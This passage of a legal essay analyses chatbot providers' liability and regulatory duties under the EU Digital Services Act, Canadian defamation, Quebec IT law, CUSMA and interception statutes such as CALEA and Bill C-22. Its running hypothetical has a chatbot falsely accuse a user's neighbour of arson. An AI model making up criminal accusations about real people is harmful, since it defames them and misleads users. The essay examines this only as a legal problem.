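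US and EU law also differ on rewriting. Under *Roommates.com*, an American service can tidy up a user's libel and stay immune. Under *L'Oréal*, a host that helps improve the presentation of a user's content can be found to have played an active role and lose its protection. A chatbot that makes a defamatory letter more persuasive at a user's request is improving its presentation. The provider would answer that software did the rewriting and gave the company no knowledge of the letter, which is closer to the reasoning in *YouTube and Cyando*. No Court of Justice ruling seems to settle the question.

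Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, in Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), would extend the DSA's liability shield for hosts to generated content as a matter of policy. Under their "stick-and-carrot" approach, providers would accept the DSA's duties to manage risks and in return would be liable for illegal replies only as a host would be. They think this would suit a technology whose output its maker can't fully predict, and would especially help smaller firms.

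The bargain would leave people like the neighbour with no claim for damages unless the provider knew about the accusation and failed to act. It also depends on the provider being able to take the accusation down, which Starbuck's account of Google's chatbot gives reason to doubt.

### Is a service that composes answers a search engine?

The DSA defines search engines separately from its three liability exemptions. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* sets out the definition in Article 3(j). An online search engine is an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" by entering a query on any subject. It must return results "in any format" in which users can find information related to the query.

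Those who wanted ChatGPT covered relied on the definition's words about format. In Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi argued that nothing in the definition requires a list of links, so a written summary of several web pages qualifies. They noted that the Commission had taken a functional approach to another DSA term when it fined X in December 2025. Lorente and Gardhouse added that the preamble to the EU's AI Act expressly describes a chatbot that searches the web and combines what it finds into a single answer. ChatGPT cannot search every website because some block OpenAI's crawlers, but Google does not index everything either, which is presumably why the drafters wrote "in principle."

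The stronger objection concerned another part of the definition, the term "intermediary service." Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fits conduit, caching or hosting at all, in an interview for *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean?* (Jahangir, 2025). Bassini and Palumbo raised the same difficulty. Lawmakers gave intermediaries special treatment because these services do not control the content. A company whose system writes the content looks more like a publisher, which the DSA does not regulate.

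The drafting history is inconclusive. The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, proposed making search engines a separate category of intermediary, with a shield like the one for caching, but the final text dropped this. Lorente and Gardhouse infer that search engines must belong to an existing category, and that hosting fits best. It is equally plausible that lawmakers left the matter unsettled. The preamble says only that search engines can benefit from the shields "to the extent that" they qualify as conduits, caches or hosts.

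On balance, the case for classifying ChatGPT's search feature as a search engine was stronger than the case against. Google Search, which the EU designated as a search engine in 2023, now writes summaries above its links. If writing answers took a service outside the definition, Google could escape its duties by replacing the links with more summaries.

Lorente and Gardhouse go further and argue that ChatGPT is a search engine even when it does not search. They reason that a model trained on much of the internet meets the same needs as an index of it, and research suggests that models retrieve some facts from their parameters in a fairly regular way. This seems a stretch, because the definition requires a search of websites and a model answering from its parameters does not consult any. An encyclopedia also answers questions on nearly every subject, but people don't call it a search engine.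 The DSA's rule for counting a search engine's users also weighs against their argument, because it refers to people who see "indexed" information.

### The decision of August 31, 2026

ChatGPT's search feature clearly exceeded the user threshold for the strictest tier, which covers search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, known as very large online search engines (VLOSEs). OpenAI reported 120.4 million for the feature in October 2025. According to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen told members of the European Parliament in February that the Commission hoped to finish its assessment by the end of March. The assessment took until the end of August, by which time the declared figure was 159.1 million.

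PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) notes that the Commission publishes user numbers as companies report them, without endorsing how they count. Google Search declares 364 million users, and Microsoft's Bing, until then the only other very large online search engine (VLOSE), declares 119 million.

The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* announced the decision along with two others about online platforms. The press release gives the reasoning in two sentences. The Commission says ChatGPT can respond to users' prompts, "including by searching the web," and is therefore "a hybrid service that qualifies as an online search engine." The press release does not explain what the service is a hybrid of, or how the Commission dealt with the doubt about intermediaries. João Pedro Quintais, a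 law professor at the University of Amsterdam, identifies three functions: search engine, platform and something like a publisher of its own content.

The Commission also did not make clear how much of ChatGPT its designation covered. Joris van Hoboken, a law professor in Brussels, had identified this as a critical question before the decision, PYMNTS reported. There have since been two kinds of answer.

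The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* reports Politico's conclusion that most ChatGPT conversations fall outside the DSA's strict duties. Those duties should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but may not when the user then discusses whom to vote for. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, complained that risks such as emotional dependency therefore escape its strongest obligations. The user numbers fit this reading, since OpenAI counted only people who used search.

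*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) treats the boundary between ChatGPT's parts as less firm. The designation decision does not appear to divide ChatGPT into parts, and OpenAI must assess risks from its service "and its related systems," which may include the chat function. In its press release, the Commission similarly said it could investigate the functions behind the service and "any related system."

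Earlier designations suggest a middle course, in which the strict duties cover only part of a service. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and WhatsApp for its public Channels feature, and private messages on both stayed outside those duties. But Snapchat's users know whether they are sending a message or posting in public. ChatGPT usually determines automatically when to search, and the same model writes the reply either way. In the conversation about the neighbour, the arson claim came in an answer that followed a web search, so it should fall within the designation on any reading. The reply to the plan for Saturday may not have involved a search. An assessment covering only the first reply would miss the more dangerous half of the conversation, and the Commission has a decent legal basis for asking OpenAI to assess both. Nobody will know whether it intends to do so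 until it begins supervising.

### What the label requires

The strict duties start four months after the Commission notified OpenAI, a date the Commission gives as "by January 2027." Until then, ChatGPT has only the general duties of any search engine in the EU, such as publishing transparency reports.

OpenAI will then have to assess the systemic risks of its service at least once a year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. The DSA lists illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, effects on elections and public security, and harm to minors and to people's physical and mental well-being. The company must also assess these risks before it launches a feature likely to have a critical effect on them. Independent auditors will check its compliance every year. Invented accusations against private people are an obvious subject for the first report. However, the duty concerns the general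 pattern and would not oblige OpenAI to fix any one person's case.

Outside researchers vetted by regulators can also request data from the company to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to examine whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. Unvetted researchers may collect whatever is publicly accessible on the service. That right has been valuable on social networks, but it will probably produce less with chatbots because most chats are private.

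OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in Europe in August 2026, and it must also publish an archive of them. Each entry must show who paid for the advertisement, how the advertiser targeted it and how many people saw it, and must stay in the archive for a year after the advertisement last ran. PPC Land lists two other rules that matter to advertisers, which require them to label advertisements and forbid profiling minors. Those rules apply to online platforms, so they may not cover a service that is only a search engine.

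A very large online search engine (VLOSE) that uses a recommender system must also offer a version that does not rely on profiling the user. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, Bassini asks when a chatbot has a recommender system. If choosing which sources to cite counts as using one, OpenAI might have to offer ChatGPT answers that ignore a user's past chats.

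The Commission can fine a company up to 6 percent of its worldwide annual turnover (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It fined the shopping site AliExpress €550 million in July 2026, the largest DSA fine so far. These cases are slow. The Commission fined another shopping site, Temu, two years after designating it in May 2024.

### Duties without a shield

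None of these duties depends on whether the provider is liable for a particular reply. Article 6 protects providers for information that users supply, however the Commission classifies the service for supervision, so a platform would have no protection for posts it wrote itself. The Next Web therefore overstated the effect of the platform label when it argued that calling ChatGPT a platform would have given OpenAI a safe harbour. Its reasoning was that platform law protects companies that host other people's content. The label might have made it easier for OpenAI's lawyers to present replies as hosted content, but it would not have changed the article's wording.

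Google's search engine has been subject to the EU's strict duties for large search engines since 2023, and in May 2026 a Munich court still held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews. From January, OpenAI could be in the same position, with a search engine's obligations to the Commission and an ordinary author's liability to people its chatbot makes false statements about.

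The search engine label may even leave the neighbour with fewer rights than someone harmed by content on a platform. Hosts must give anyone a way to report illegal content, and platforms must also handle complaints about their decisions. The DSA does not impose these duties on search engines as such. If a court agreed that ChatGPT hosts prompts but not replies, the neighbour could require OpenAI to consider a notice about text a user wrote and stored there, but not about a sentence the model wrote. In practice, OpenAI might well act on both.

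The Commission could still label ChatGPT an online platform as well. An online platform stores information and disseminates it to the public at a user's request. Lorente and Gardhouse think custom GPTs fit this definition because any registered user can find and open them. Ordinary chats do not fit it. Chats shared by link do not fit it for now either, because ChatGPT has no public gallery of them. The number of custom GPT users is not public, so it is unclear whether it would reach 45 million.

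### Rival chatbots and chatbots that don't search

Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine* recognises that the Commission's short reasoning would apply to any general chatbot that can search the web. Rivals with fewer than 45 million EU users would have the general duties of a search engine but not the strict ones. Whether a chatbot reaches that threshold could depend on how its users are counted. OpenAI reported only users of its search feature, but Lorente and Gardhouse think every ChatGPT user should count, because the service can start a search in any conversation without being asked. A competitor near the threshold would have good reason to prefer OpenAI's method, which gives a lower count.

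A chatbot without web search is probably not a search engine under Article 3(j), however many people use it. This would exclude a companion app whose characters reply only from the model's training, even though Schaldemose's worry about emotional dependency applies most to such an app. The app might still be an online platform if users can publish characters for others to chat with, by the same reasoning as for custom GPTs. An app that offers a single character designed by the company would fit neither category. The EU's AI Act would still apply, but its rules on systemic risk apply to the largest models and were not written to protect lonely teenagers.

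The rules that apply to a chatbot also depend on where the company offers it. Grok answers people on X, which the Commission has designated as a very large platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X. Bassini and Palumbo pointed out in April that the Commission could act against X for what Grok did on the network, but not clearly against Grok as a separate app. The August decision narrows that gap if the separate app searches the web and has enough European users.

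Being classified as a search engine can also help a chatbot company. The *Digital Markets Act* obliges Google to share search data with competitors, and Search Engine Journal reported that, under a July 2026 decision, chatbots with search functions can qualify for this data if they meet the law's definition of a search engine. The same law could later restrict OpenAI, since it already covers online search engines and Vermeulen and Lemoine no longer think it far-fetched that ChatGPT could become a "gatekeeper," the law's term for dominant services subject to these restrictions.

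## Does Canadian law have an intermediary shield a chatbot provider could use?

Canada has no general statute like Section 230, and no federal equivalent of the DSA's liability exemptions. If the neighbour sued in Ontario over the invented arson charge, the provider would have to find a defence in the judge-made law of defamation. In Quebec it could also try a 2001 provincial statute. Federal copyright law protects intermediaries, but those protections would help only against the newspaper's claim. Canada has also promised, in a trade agreement with the United States and Mexico, not to treat online services as if they had written other people's content.

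Some of these rules excuse a company that did not know about the words or had no control over them, while others cover only words that someone else supplied. A chatbot provider can often truthfully say that nobody at the company knew what the model had told a user, but it will struggle to name anyone else who wrote the arson claim.

### Links, quotations and innocent distributors

Outside Quebec, a libel claimant has little to prove and even a careful defendant can lose, so liability depends heavily on who counts as having published the words.

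In *Crookes v. Newton* (2011), the Supreme Court of Canada considered whether linking to an article makes someone its publisher. Jon Newton had written a blog post about free speech that linked to an article Wayne Crookes considered defamatory. Newton did not repeat the accusations or comment on them. Crookes sued him as a publisher of the article and lost. Justice Abella, writing for the majority, compared a link to a footnote, which points readers to a source but gives the person who added the footnote no control over the source's content. WILMap's database entry *Supreme Court of Canada, Crookes v. Newton, 2011 SCC 47* adds that a claimant must prove the defendant's "knowing involvement" in publishing the words.

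The majority's protection for links does not apply when the linking text itself conveys the accusation. Suppose again that the newspaper had wrongly reported that the neighbour took a hammer to the fence. Under *Crookes*, a chatbot that gave only a link to the page would not have published anything defamatory. But defamation law generally treats a person who repeats a libel as publishing it again, so the provider could be liable in Ontario if the chatbot accurately quoted the sentence. Section 230 would probably protect the same quotation in the United States.

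The provider could fall back on innocent dissemination for the hammer sentence. Like the American rule for bookshops, this defence protects distributors who did not know of the libel, but they must also have had no reason to suspect it and not have been negligent in missing it. A provider whose software passed on a newspaper's mistake has a reasonable claim to the defence, at least until somebody complains.

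The defence fits the arson claim badly because it protects people who pass on text that someone else has written. A chatbot provider also has more reason to suspect libel than a bookseller, who can assume that most books contain none. Providers warn every user that their chatbots make mistakes, and some of those mistakes are about people.

A bolder argument is that the provider never published the arson claim, since no one there had any "knowing involvement" in it. The wording of *Crookes* gives this some support. But Newton had no control over the linked article, while a provider trains or licenses the model, writes its instructions and decides what its filters block. A court could well find this involvement enough, even if nobody chose the particular sentence. MacIsaac's suit against Google might have tested the point, but it ended before any ruling. The *Moffatt* tribunal readily treated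 a chatbot's words as the airline's own.

### Copyright's exception for conduits

Under Canada's Copyright Act, a business does not communicate a work to the public if it only supplies the means for another person to do so. SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted internet providers to pay for music that travelled over their networks. In *SOCAN v. Canadian Assn. of Internet Providers* (2004), the Supreme Court of Canada held that this rule protects an internet provider that acts as a conduit and has no part in the content.

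The providers also cached popular pages, but the Court did not think this disqualified them from the exception. The legal research company Alexi quotes the Court's explanation, from a 2015 case, that the providers still acted mainly as a conduit and cached pages only to make the service faster and cheaper.

A chatbot that quotes a sentence from a newspaper's page is not a conduit in this sense, because the newspaper is not using it to send the article to the user. The chatbot fetches the page, chooses the sentence and puts it in its own reply. The provider might still win a copyright case because one sentence is usually too little to infringe, but that argument does not depend on the provider being an intermediary.

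Parliament added narrower safe harbours in 2012 for network services, caching, hosting and search tools, but none of them is a defence to defamation. They might cover the part of a chatbot that finds and links to pages, but they would not make the text it generates someone else's work.

### Quebec and the false conviction

Quebec comes closest to having a general shield. Its *An Act to establish a legal framework for information technology* (2001) mainly gives electronic documents the same legal value as paper, but it also limits the liability of intermediaries. Under section 22, a host is not responsible for what users do with the documents they store, and a search service is not responsible for what people do with its results. Either may become responsible if it learns of an illicit activity and does not act promptly. Under section 27, intermediaries need not monitor what they carry or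 look for wrongdoing.

The leading case involves an accusation much like the one against the neighbour. In 2006 a former employee of a real estate firm falsely claimed on a complaints website that one of the firm's executives, whom the courts call A.B., had been convicted of child molestation. A.B. found the post in 2007 by searching for their own name, and a friend asked Google to remove it from its results. Google refused, citing Section 230. A New York lawyer then told A.B. that the one-year limit for suing the author had passed and that Section 230 barred a suit against Google. The usual justification for protecting an intermediary, that the claimant can still sue the author, was therefore weak in this case.

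In 2009 the Royal Canadian Mounted Police certified that A.B. had no criminal convictions, and Google removed the link from its Canadian search results. The link came back several times, and Google removed it again. After *Crookes*, Google changed its policy. In December 2015 it agreed to remove the title, the excerpt and the stored copy of the page, but it left the link itself.

A.B. sued Google in Quebec, and in March 2023 Justice Hussain of the Superior Court ordered the company to pay $500,000 and to keep the false post out of search results shown in the province. Google had described itself as both a curator of search results and a neutral intermediary. According to Sookman (2023), the judge regarded it as a curator and not as a neutral intermediary.

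Both sides appealed. In *A.B. c. Google*, decided by the Quebec Court of Appeal in February 2026, Justice Moore held that *Crookes* could not simply be carried over into Quebec law, where liability for defamation depends on fault rather than on a technical concept of publication. Moore also read section 22 as imposing a duty as well as providing a shield. Under this reading, an intermediary need not look for illicit content, but it must act once it knows of some, which in this case meant removing the link.

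The duty arises only when the intermediary is reasonably certain that the content is unlawful. It can ask for proof, and if a statement is only arguably libellous, the intermediary may be entitled to wait for a court's decision. It can also plead technical difficulty, such as when its system keeps indexing a page that it has removed. Google could not rely on either excuse, because A.B. had the police certificate and Google had removed the link before. The court cut the compensation to $25,000 but added $1.5 million in punitive damages for ignoring a well-documented complaint.

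Barry Sookman (2026), in *Quebec IT Framework Act decision impact on search engines*, argues that the court turned a safe harbour into a source of liability. Section 22 says an intermediary "may incur responsibility," which suggests that another law has to impose the liability. Elsewhere, the same statute creates duties in much plainer language. Sookman's reading seems more natural, but it may make little practical difference in Quebec. The Civil Code already makes people liable for harm they cause through fault, and Hussain had also found Google at fault under the Code. A company that has proof of a false accusation and does nothing therefore risks liability on either reading.

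Whether a chatbot provider could use the shield depends on which part of the conversation the neighbour complains about. If the chatbot linked to a web page that falsely accused the neighbour of arson, the provider would be offering a search tool, as Google was. A police record check would probably be enough proof to require the provider to remove the link.

The user's saved messages fit section 22's rule on hosting. A host that learns that stored documents are being used for an illicit activity must block access to them or "otherwise prevent the pursuit of the activity." If a filter flagged the plan to hurt the neighbour on Saturday and an employee read it, an injured neighbour could argue that the provider had to act. That argument might fail because typing out a plan may not count as using a stored document for an illicit activity.

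The section does not cover the arson claim itself, because it protects intermediaries from responsibility for what users do, and the user did not invent the charge. Moore also said that the section does not apply to content creators. Quebec's rule for conduits would not help either, because a conduit loses its protection if it is the sender of a document or alters the information in it.

Losing the shield may hurt a provider less in Quebec than in Ontario, because the neighbour would still have to prove fault under the Civil Code. The provider could argue that it had taken reasonable care and did not know about the false accusation. That argument would be much weaker after a documented complaint. The provider might then say that it could not stop its model from repeating the accusation in new words, but a judge would probably ask why it had not filtered the accusation out.

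### The promise in the trade agreement

Article 19.17 of the Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA, or USMCA in the United States), in force since July 2020, looks like a Canadian version of Section 230. It borrows the American law's terms "interactive computer service" and "information content provider," and it also protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It does not apply to intellectual property or prevent a country from enforcing its criminal law.

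Under the treaty's main rule, according to the US government's copy of the chapter, *Digital Trade* (2023), countries may not treat a service as the content provider when deciding liability, except to the extent that it has "in whole or in part, created, or developed the information." This protection depends on whether the service supplied the words, whereas Section 230's depends on whether someone else did.

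The two versions give the same answer for most websites, but they could differ when no human wrote the words. Section 230 probably does not cover the arson claim. Under the treaty, a provider could argue that nobody created the claim, so the exception does not apply and the protection remains. That argument is probably wrong, because the provider's system composed the claim and the ordinary meaning of "created" covers a company that makes things by machine. The phrase "to the extent" also suits a mixed reply, since the article could protect the provider for the sentence about the fence but leave it liable for the one about arson.

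Canada reads the article narrowly. Global Affairs Canada's *Canadian Statement on Implementation* (2020) describes it as protecting services from civil liability for harmful content that users upload, such as defamatory statements. On this reading, the article does not cover a chatbot's own replies, because users do not upload them. The Statement adds that the article does not affect a country's ability to adopt measures against harmful online content. The government would presumably count Bill C-34, its proposal for regulating chatbots, as such a measure.

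Canada changed no legislation to comply. A footnote to the article lets countries meet their obligations through "existing legal doctrines" applied by judges, and the Statement says Canada mostly relies on doctrines such as defamation. In the common-law provinces, this means *Crookes* and innocent dissemination. It is debatable whether those rules give as much protection as the article requires, because a distributor loses the innocent dissemination defence on learning of the libel, and the article has no such limit. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), reporting on work by Canadian and American law clinics, recommended that federal and provincial legislators consider bringing Canadian law into line with the agreement.

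Google relied on the article as a defence in *A.B.*, arguing that Quebec's Civil Code had to be read consistently with the treaty and so had to protect search engines as broadly as Section 230 does. The trial judge rejected this argument, and no Canadian court appears to have accepted it since. One obstacle is that the federal act implementing the treaty requires judges to read laws consistently with the treaty only when they interpret that act or other federal laws that carry out the treaty. Defamation, however, is mainly a matter of provincial law.

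Sookman thinks the appeal ruling may conflict with the article, because the court never decided whether Google was acting as a content provider or a passive intermediary when it showed the bare link. That is a fair concern about search engines, since Google did not write the post. Quebec could reply that its court held Google liable for failing to act once Google had proof, and did not treat it as the author. Even if Sookman is right, the conflict would be a matter for the three governments and would not help a chatbot provider whose own system made up the accusation.

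### The 2026 review

The three countries had to decide by July 1, 2026 whether to extend the agreement. Van Dyk (2026) reported in *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’* that the United States declined, which means a review every year. The agreement remains in force, and as of October 18, *USMCA Joint Review Tracker / Digital Trade* (2026), from ICPA, an association of trade compliance professionals, showed no change to the digital trade chapter.

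Canada suspended its talks with Washington in August and imposed retaliatory tariffs in September. *U.S. won't drop digital issues in trade talks* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that Canada's former chief negotiator, Steve Verheul, expects the United States to keep pressing complaints about digital policy, including the Online News Act, which requires large platforms to bargain with news publishers. The ICPA lists a clarification of platform liability among possible changes, but had found no comprehensive US proposal for the chapter. The argument about AI in the review has mostly concerned another article, which restricts governments from demanding companies' source code. Washington is taking public comments for the 2027 review until January 12, so chatbot companies can still ask for Article 19.17 to cover generated replies.

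## Must a chatbot provider make conversations available for interception?

Suppose the police hear about the plan to attack the neighbour on Saturday and want to read the user's next messages as they arrive. This would be interception, which means acquiring a message in transit rather than collecting a stored copy later. The law sometimes requires companies to have interception equipment ready, because a judge's permission is of little use if nobody can make the copy.

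Interception law could also apply to the provider itself, because the provider records its users' chats and secretly recording other people's conversations is usually a crime. Whether the provider is doing that depends mostly on whether it counts as a party to the chats.

### The American duty on networks

In the early 1990s the FBI worried that new digital phone equipment would make wiretaps impossible. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which requires telecommunications carriers to be able, once a court has authorised it, to isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to the police as they happen. The police may not dictate how a carrier designs its network.

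CALEA excludes information services, which it defines to include electronic messaging. Chatbots are information services under the Communications Act. But CALEA defines carriers more broadly than that act does, so the FCC can extend it to a "switching or transmission service" that has replaced a substantial part of local telephone service. The FCC did this in 2005 for broadband companies and internet phone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. A federal appeals court upheld the decision the next year, although the FCC then classified broadband as an information service under the Communications Act. CALEA is unlikely to cover chatbots in this way, because they don't switch or transmit anyone's calls.

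The duty therefore falls on the user's internet company, which can give the police little. The chatbot app encrypts the prompt on the user's device and the provider's servers decrypt it, so the internet company carries data that it can't read. CALEA requires a carrier to decrypt only if it supplied the encryption and has the key. With a tap on the user's connection, the police would learn that the user was contacting a chatbot and when, but nothing about Saturday. They could learn more from an ordinary phone call. In December 2024 OpenAI opened an American phone number for ChatGPT, and a wiretap on a caller's line would have picked up both sides of the conversation.

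The police can also ask the provider for help. The federal Wiretap Act of 1968 makes unauthorised interception a crime and sets out how judges can permit it. A judge who permits an interception can order a communications provider, or any "other person" whose help is needed, to give technical assistance. A chatbot provider would have to help using the systems it already had, but would not have to build anything in advance.

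Even that duty has limits. In 2003 the Ninth Circuit ruled against an FBI order to a company that ran an emergency call service in cars. The company could open a car's microphone so that agents could listen, but the driver then lost the emergency service, and the statute allows only minimal interference with a customer's service. Copying a user's prompts to the police should not interfere with the chatbot, so a provider would have trouble making the same objection.

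### What Canada's Bill C-22 would require

Canada has no general equivalent of CALEA. According to Canada Regulatory Review, only mobile wireless carriers must currently maintain the ability to intercept communications. An MP speaking for Bill C-22 said that other companies sometimes receive court orders and are "genuinely unable to comply" because they never built the means to do so (openparliament.ca). Part 2 of the bill would address this with a new statute, the Supporting Authorized Access to Information Act.

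Part 2 of Bill C-22 comes from an earlier bill, C-2, and keeps its broad definitions, according to the law firm Fasken (2026). The government introduced C-22 in March 2026, and the House of Commons passed it on June 18 after the government cut debate short, according to Global News' *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes* (2026).

The House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-22* (2026), as passed by MPs, defines an electronic service as one that stores, sends, receives or shares information by electronic or similar means, or that involves its "creation" or "processing." An electronic service provider is anyone who offers such a service to people in Canada, or who offers one and does some of their business there. A chatbot provider clearly qualifies, even without a Canadian office, as does an estate agent whose website has a chatbot it licenses. Almost any business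 with a website seems to qualify too.

CALEA exempts companies that generate and process information from the duty to build in wiretap capability, while C-22 would cover companies because they create and process information.

A company would not have to build anything just because it is an electronic service provider, though it would have to help test equipment if the minister of public safety asked. Cabinet could impose heavier duties by listing classes of "core providers" in a schedule and making regulations for them about technical capabilities, equipment and the retention of some metadata. The regulations could distinguish between companies by type of service and number of Canadian users. The schedule is blank in the bill, so nobody knows yet whether chatbots would be on it.

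Alternatively, the minister could impose the same duties on a single company by order, whether or not it was a core provider. The minister would first have to hear from the company, and the order would need approval from the Intelligence Commissioner, who reviews whether the minister's conclusions are reasonable, to be valid. The order could last up to two years, and the company generally could not tell anyone that it existed. Disobeying it could bring a penalty of up to $250,000, or a fine of up to $500,000 on conviction, and each further day of disobedience would count as a separate violation.

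A chatbot provider seems more likely to be covered by a ministerial order than by the regulations. The minister's speaking notes, in Public Safety Canada's *Parliamentary Committee Notes* (2026), describe these orders as a way to deal with "new technologies that are developed and not captured in the regulations." The same notes list OpenAI, Apple and Meta as foreign companies from which the police could request data under another part of the bill.

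Part 2 defines "access" to include interception, as defined in Canada's Criminal Code. The government could therefore require a provider to build a system that sent the police a copy of one user's prompts and replies as they appeared. The police would still need legal authority to use it. In an emergency, the Code already allows them to intercept without a judge's authorisation if they reasonably believe interception is immediately necessary to prevent serious harm and one of the people communicating is the likely offender or victim. The plan for Saturday could well meet that test. At present, though, the police would see the next message in time only if the provider's engineers could improvise a way to send it.

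### The fight over Part 2

The government argues that Part 2 gives the police no new power to intercept anything and only ensures that companies can obey orders that judges can already make. This is accurate as a description of legal authority. But a power that the police can use at any time threatens privacy more than one they can rarely use in practice, so building the equipment increases the threat to privacy.

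Khoo, Robertson and Israel (2026), in *(Un)forced Errors*, a submission from the Citizen Lab at the University of Toronto and the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, object that the government could impose an almost open-ended set of duties on almost any online company. They recommend withdrawing Part 2. They also dispute the claim that Canada is only catching up with its intelligence allies, since the American and New Zealand interception capability laws cover only phone and internet access companies.

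Their security argument relies on what has happened to existing systems. When the US National Security Agency tested phone switches built to comply with CALEA, it found a security flaw in every one. More recently, Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that investigators link to the Chinese government, broke into the American interception system. Interception systems are attractive targets because they collect the communications of people a government finds interesting.

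The companies made similar complaints to the Senate. In *No Compromise*, Michael Geist (2026), a University of Ottawa law professor and persistent critic of the bill, reports that Apple told senators the bill would still let the government force companies to stop offering end-to-end encryption or to build back doors into it. He also reports that Windscribe, which sells private internet connections, testified that it would have to leave Canada if the bill passed unchanged.

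Senator John McNair asked four police witnesses whether they would accept a requirement that the technical duties be necessary and proportionate, and all four said no. The bill already listed factors for the minister and cabinet to weigh, including cost, privacy and cybersecurity, but a duty to weigh factors is much looser than a duty to meet a test. The Privacy Commissioner had recommended the requirement, and the Intelligence Commissioner had suggested that senators consider making the minister address proportionality.

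The Senate's national security committee added the requirement anyway, by 10 votes to 2. Geist (2026) reports in *Doubling Down on Metadata* that it was one of only three amendments, out of 11, that passed over the objection of the bill's sponsor, Senator Baltej Dhillon. On December 3 the full Senate passed the amended bill by 58 votes to 6, with three abstentions, and sent it back to the House of Commons. As of December 5 the House had not decided whether to accept the changes. Both chambers must agree on the same text before the bill can become law. Part 2 would then take effect only on a date cabinet chose.

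The amendment could matter a good deal to chatbot providers. OpenAI keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them, so the police can usually get the text with an order for stored records. A provider could argue that live access is unnecessary when its servers will hold a copy of the same words a second later. The police would then have to explain why they needed the next message immediately. They could do so for an imminent attack, but perhaps not for tax fraud. Without the amendment, the minister could weigh the benefit of live access as one factor among several.

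Senator Pierre Dalphond defended the bill by asking why Canada should demand less of Meta, Google, Apple, Microsoft and Signal than the United States does. The bill's decryption clause follows CALEA's wording, but Geist (2026) points out in *I Obviously Believe It Can* that CALEA doesn't cover these companies' messaging services. It doesn't cover chatbots either. The Canadian bill therefore takes a limit that Congress wrote for phone companies and applies it to companies that Congress chose not to cover.

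In evidence to a parliamentary committee, published by the House of Commons of Canada, Professor West took a position between the two camps. West supports lawful access reform but says providers "alone should flip the switch" that gives access to their systems. For a chatbot, the police would send the provider an order and its staff would turn on copying for one account. The police would have no standing connection that they could operate themselves. This would protect against secret misuse by the police, but a hacker who got into the provider's system could still use the copying function.

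### Encryption when the company has to read the message

Under the decryption clause in C-22, a company need not decrypt what its customers have encrypted unless it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. This protects Signal, the encrypted messaging app, fairly well. Signal supplies the encryption, but only the sender's and recipient's devices hold the keys, so Signal cannot decrypt the messages. The dispute is whether the government could use another part of the bill to make Signal change that design. Signal has told committees of both chambers that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

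An ordinary chatbot provider, by contrast, supplies the encryption between the user's device and its servers and holds the keys at its own end, because its model cannot answer an encrypted prompt. The clause therefore gives it almost no protection. Even a complete ban on weakening end-to-end encryption would not change this, because the provider is one of the endpoints and can already read the messages.

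On the last day of debate, Senator Yuen Pau Woo proposed an amendment to prevent Part 2 from ever compelling a company to decrypt information or weaken any electronic protection. The Senate rejected it by 49 votes to 13. As Geist describes it, the amendment dropped the exception for companies that hold the keys, so it would have given chatbot providers protection that the existing clause doesn't. They would still have had to obey warrants under other laws, and could have done so easily because they hold readable copies of the conversations.

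Under the bill's other limit, a company need not obey a regulation or order that would make it introduce a "systemic vulnerability" into a service. This is a weakness in electronic protections, such as encryption or authentication, that creates a credible risk of an unauthorised person accessing secure information. In the version that MPs passed, the risk was judged by recognised international technical standards. The Senate dropped that condition and extended the definition to cover the alteration of data, but kept an exclusion for risks that affect only people already subject to a warrant or similar order.

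A live feed of chatbot conversations to the police would not break encryption, but someone could steal the credentials that operate it. A provider could argue that this is a weakness in authentication. The argument is reasonable but weaker than Signal's, because hackers who broke into an ordinary provider's servers could already find many readable conversations. The feed would make that risk somewhat worse, whereas a back door in Signal would create a risk that its design is meant to rule out.

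Some companies now run models in a way that puts them closer to Signal. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, sends certain AI requests to servers that Apple says even its own staff cannot look into and that delete the request after answering it. The model still processes the prompt in readable form, but Apple says the company cannot read it. If that is right, Apple lacks "the information necessary to decrypt," and the clause protects it. An order to add a copying function would then raise the same issue as an order to Signal. The government might reply that a change aimed at one suspect creates a risk only for that suspect. But Apple's devices are meant to refuse any server whose software Apple has not published for inspection, so a secret version for one user may be impossible without weakening the check for everyone.

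A duty to make conversations available for interception gives providers an odd incentive to log every chat in readable form. A provider that does so can satisfy the police cheaply, while one that spends money to make its users' conversations unreadable to itself is more likely to end up in a dispute with the minister. A model that runs entirely on the user's computer avoids the problem because no company receives the prompt.

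### Interception duties in the European Union

Each EU country decides when its police may intercept communications, and EU law mostly affects which companies must be ready to help. Under the Electronic Communications Code, a country can require companies to enable lawful interception as a condition of operating a network or communications service. These conditions don't apply to messaging apps that don't use phone numbers, although a country's own laws may still cover them. A chatbot is probably not a communications service at all, except perhaps for the human messages in a group chat, so the Code gives even less basis for requiring its provider to enable interception.

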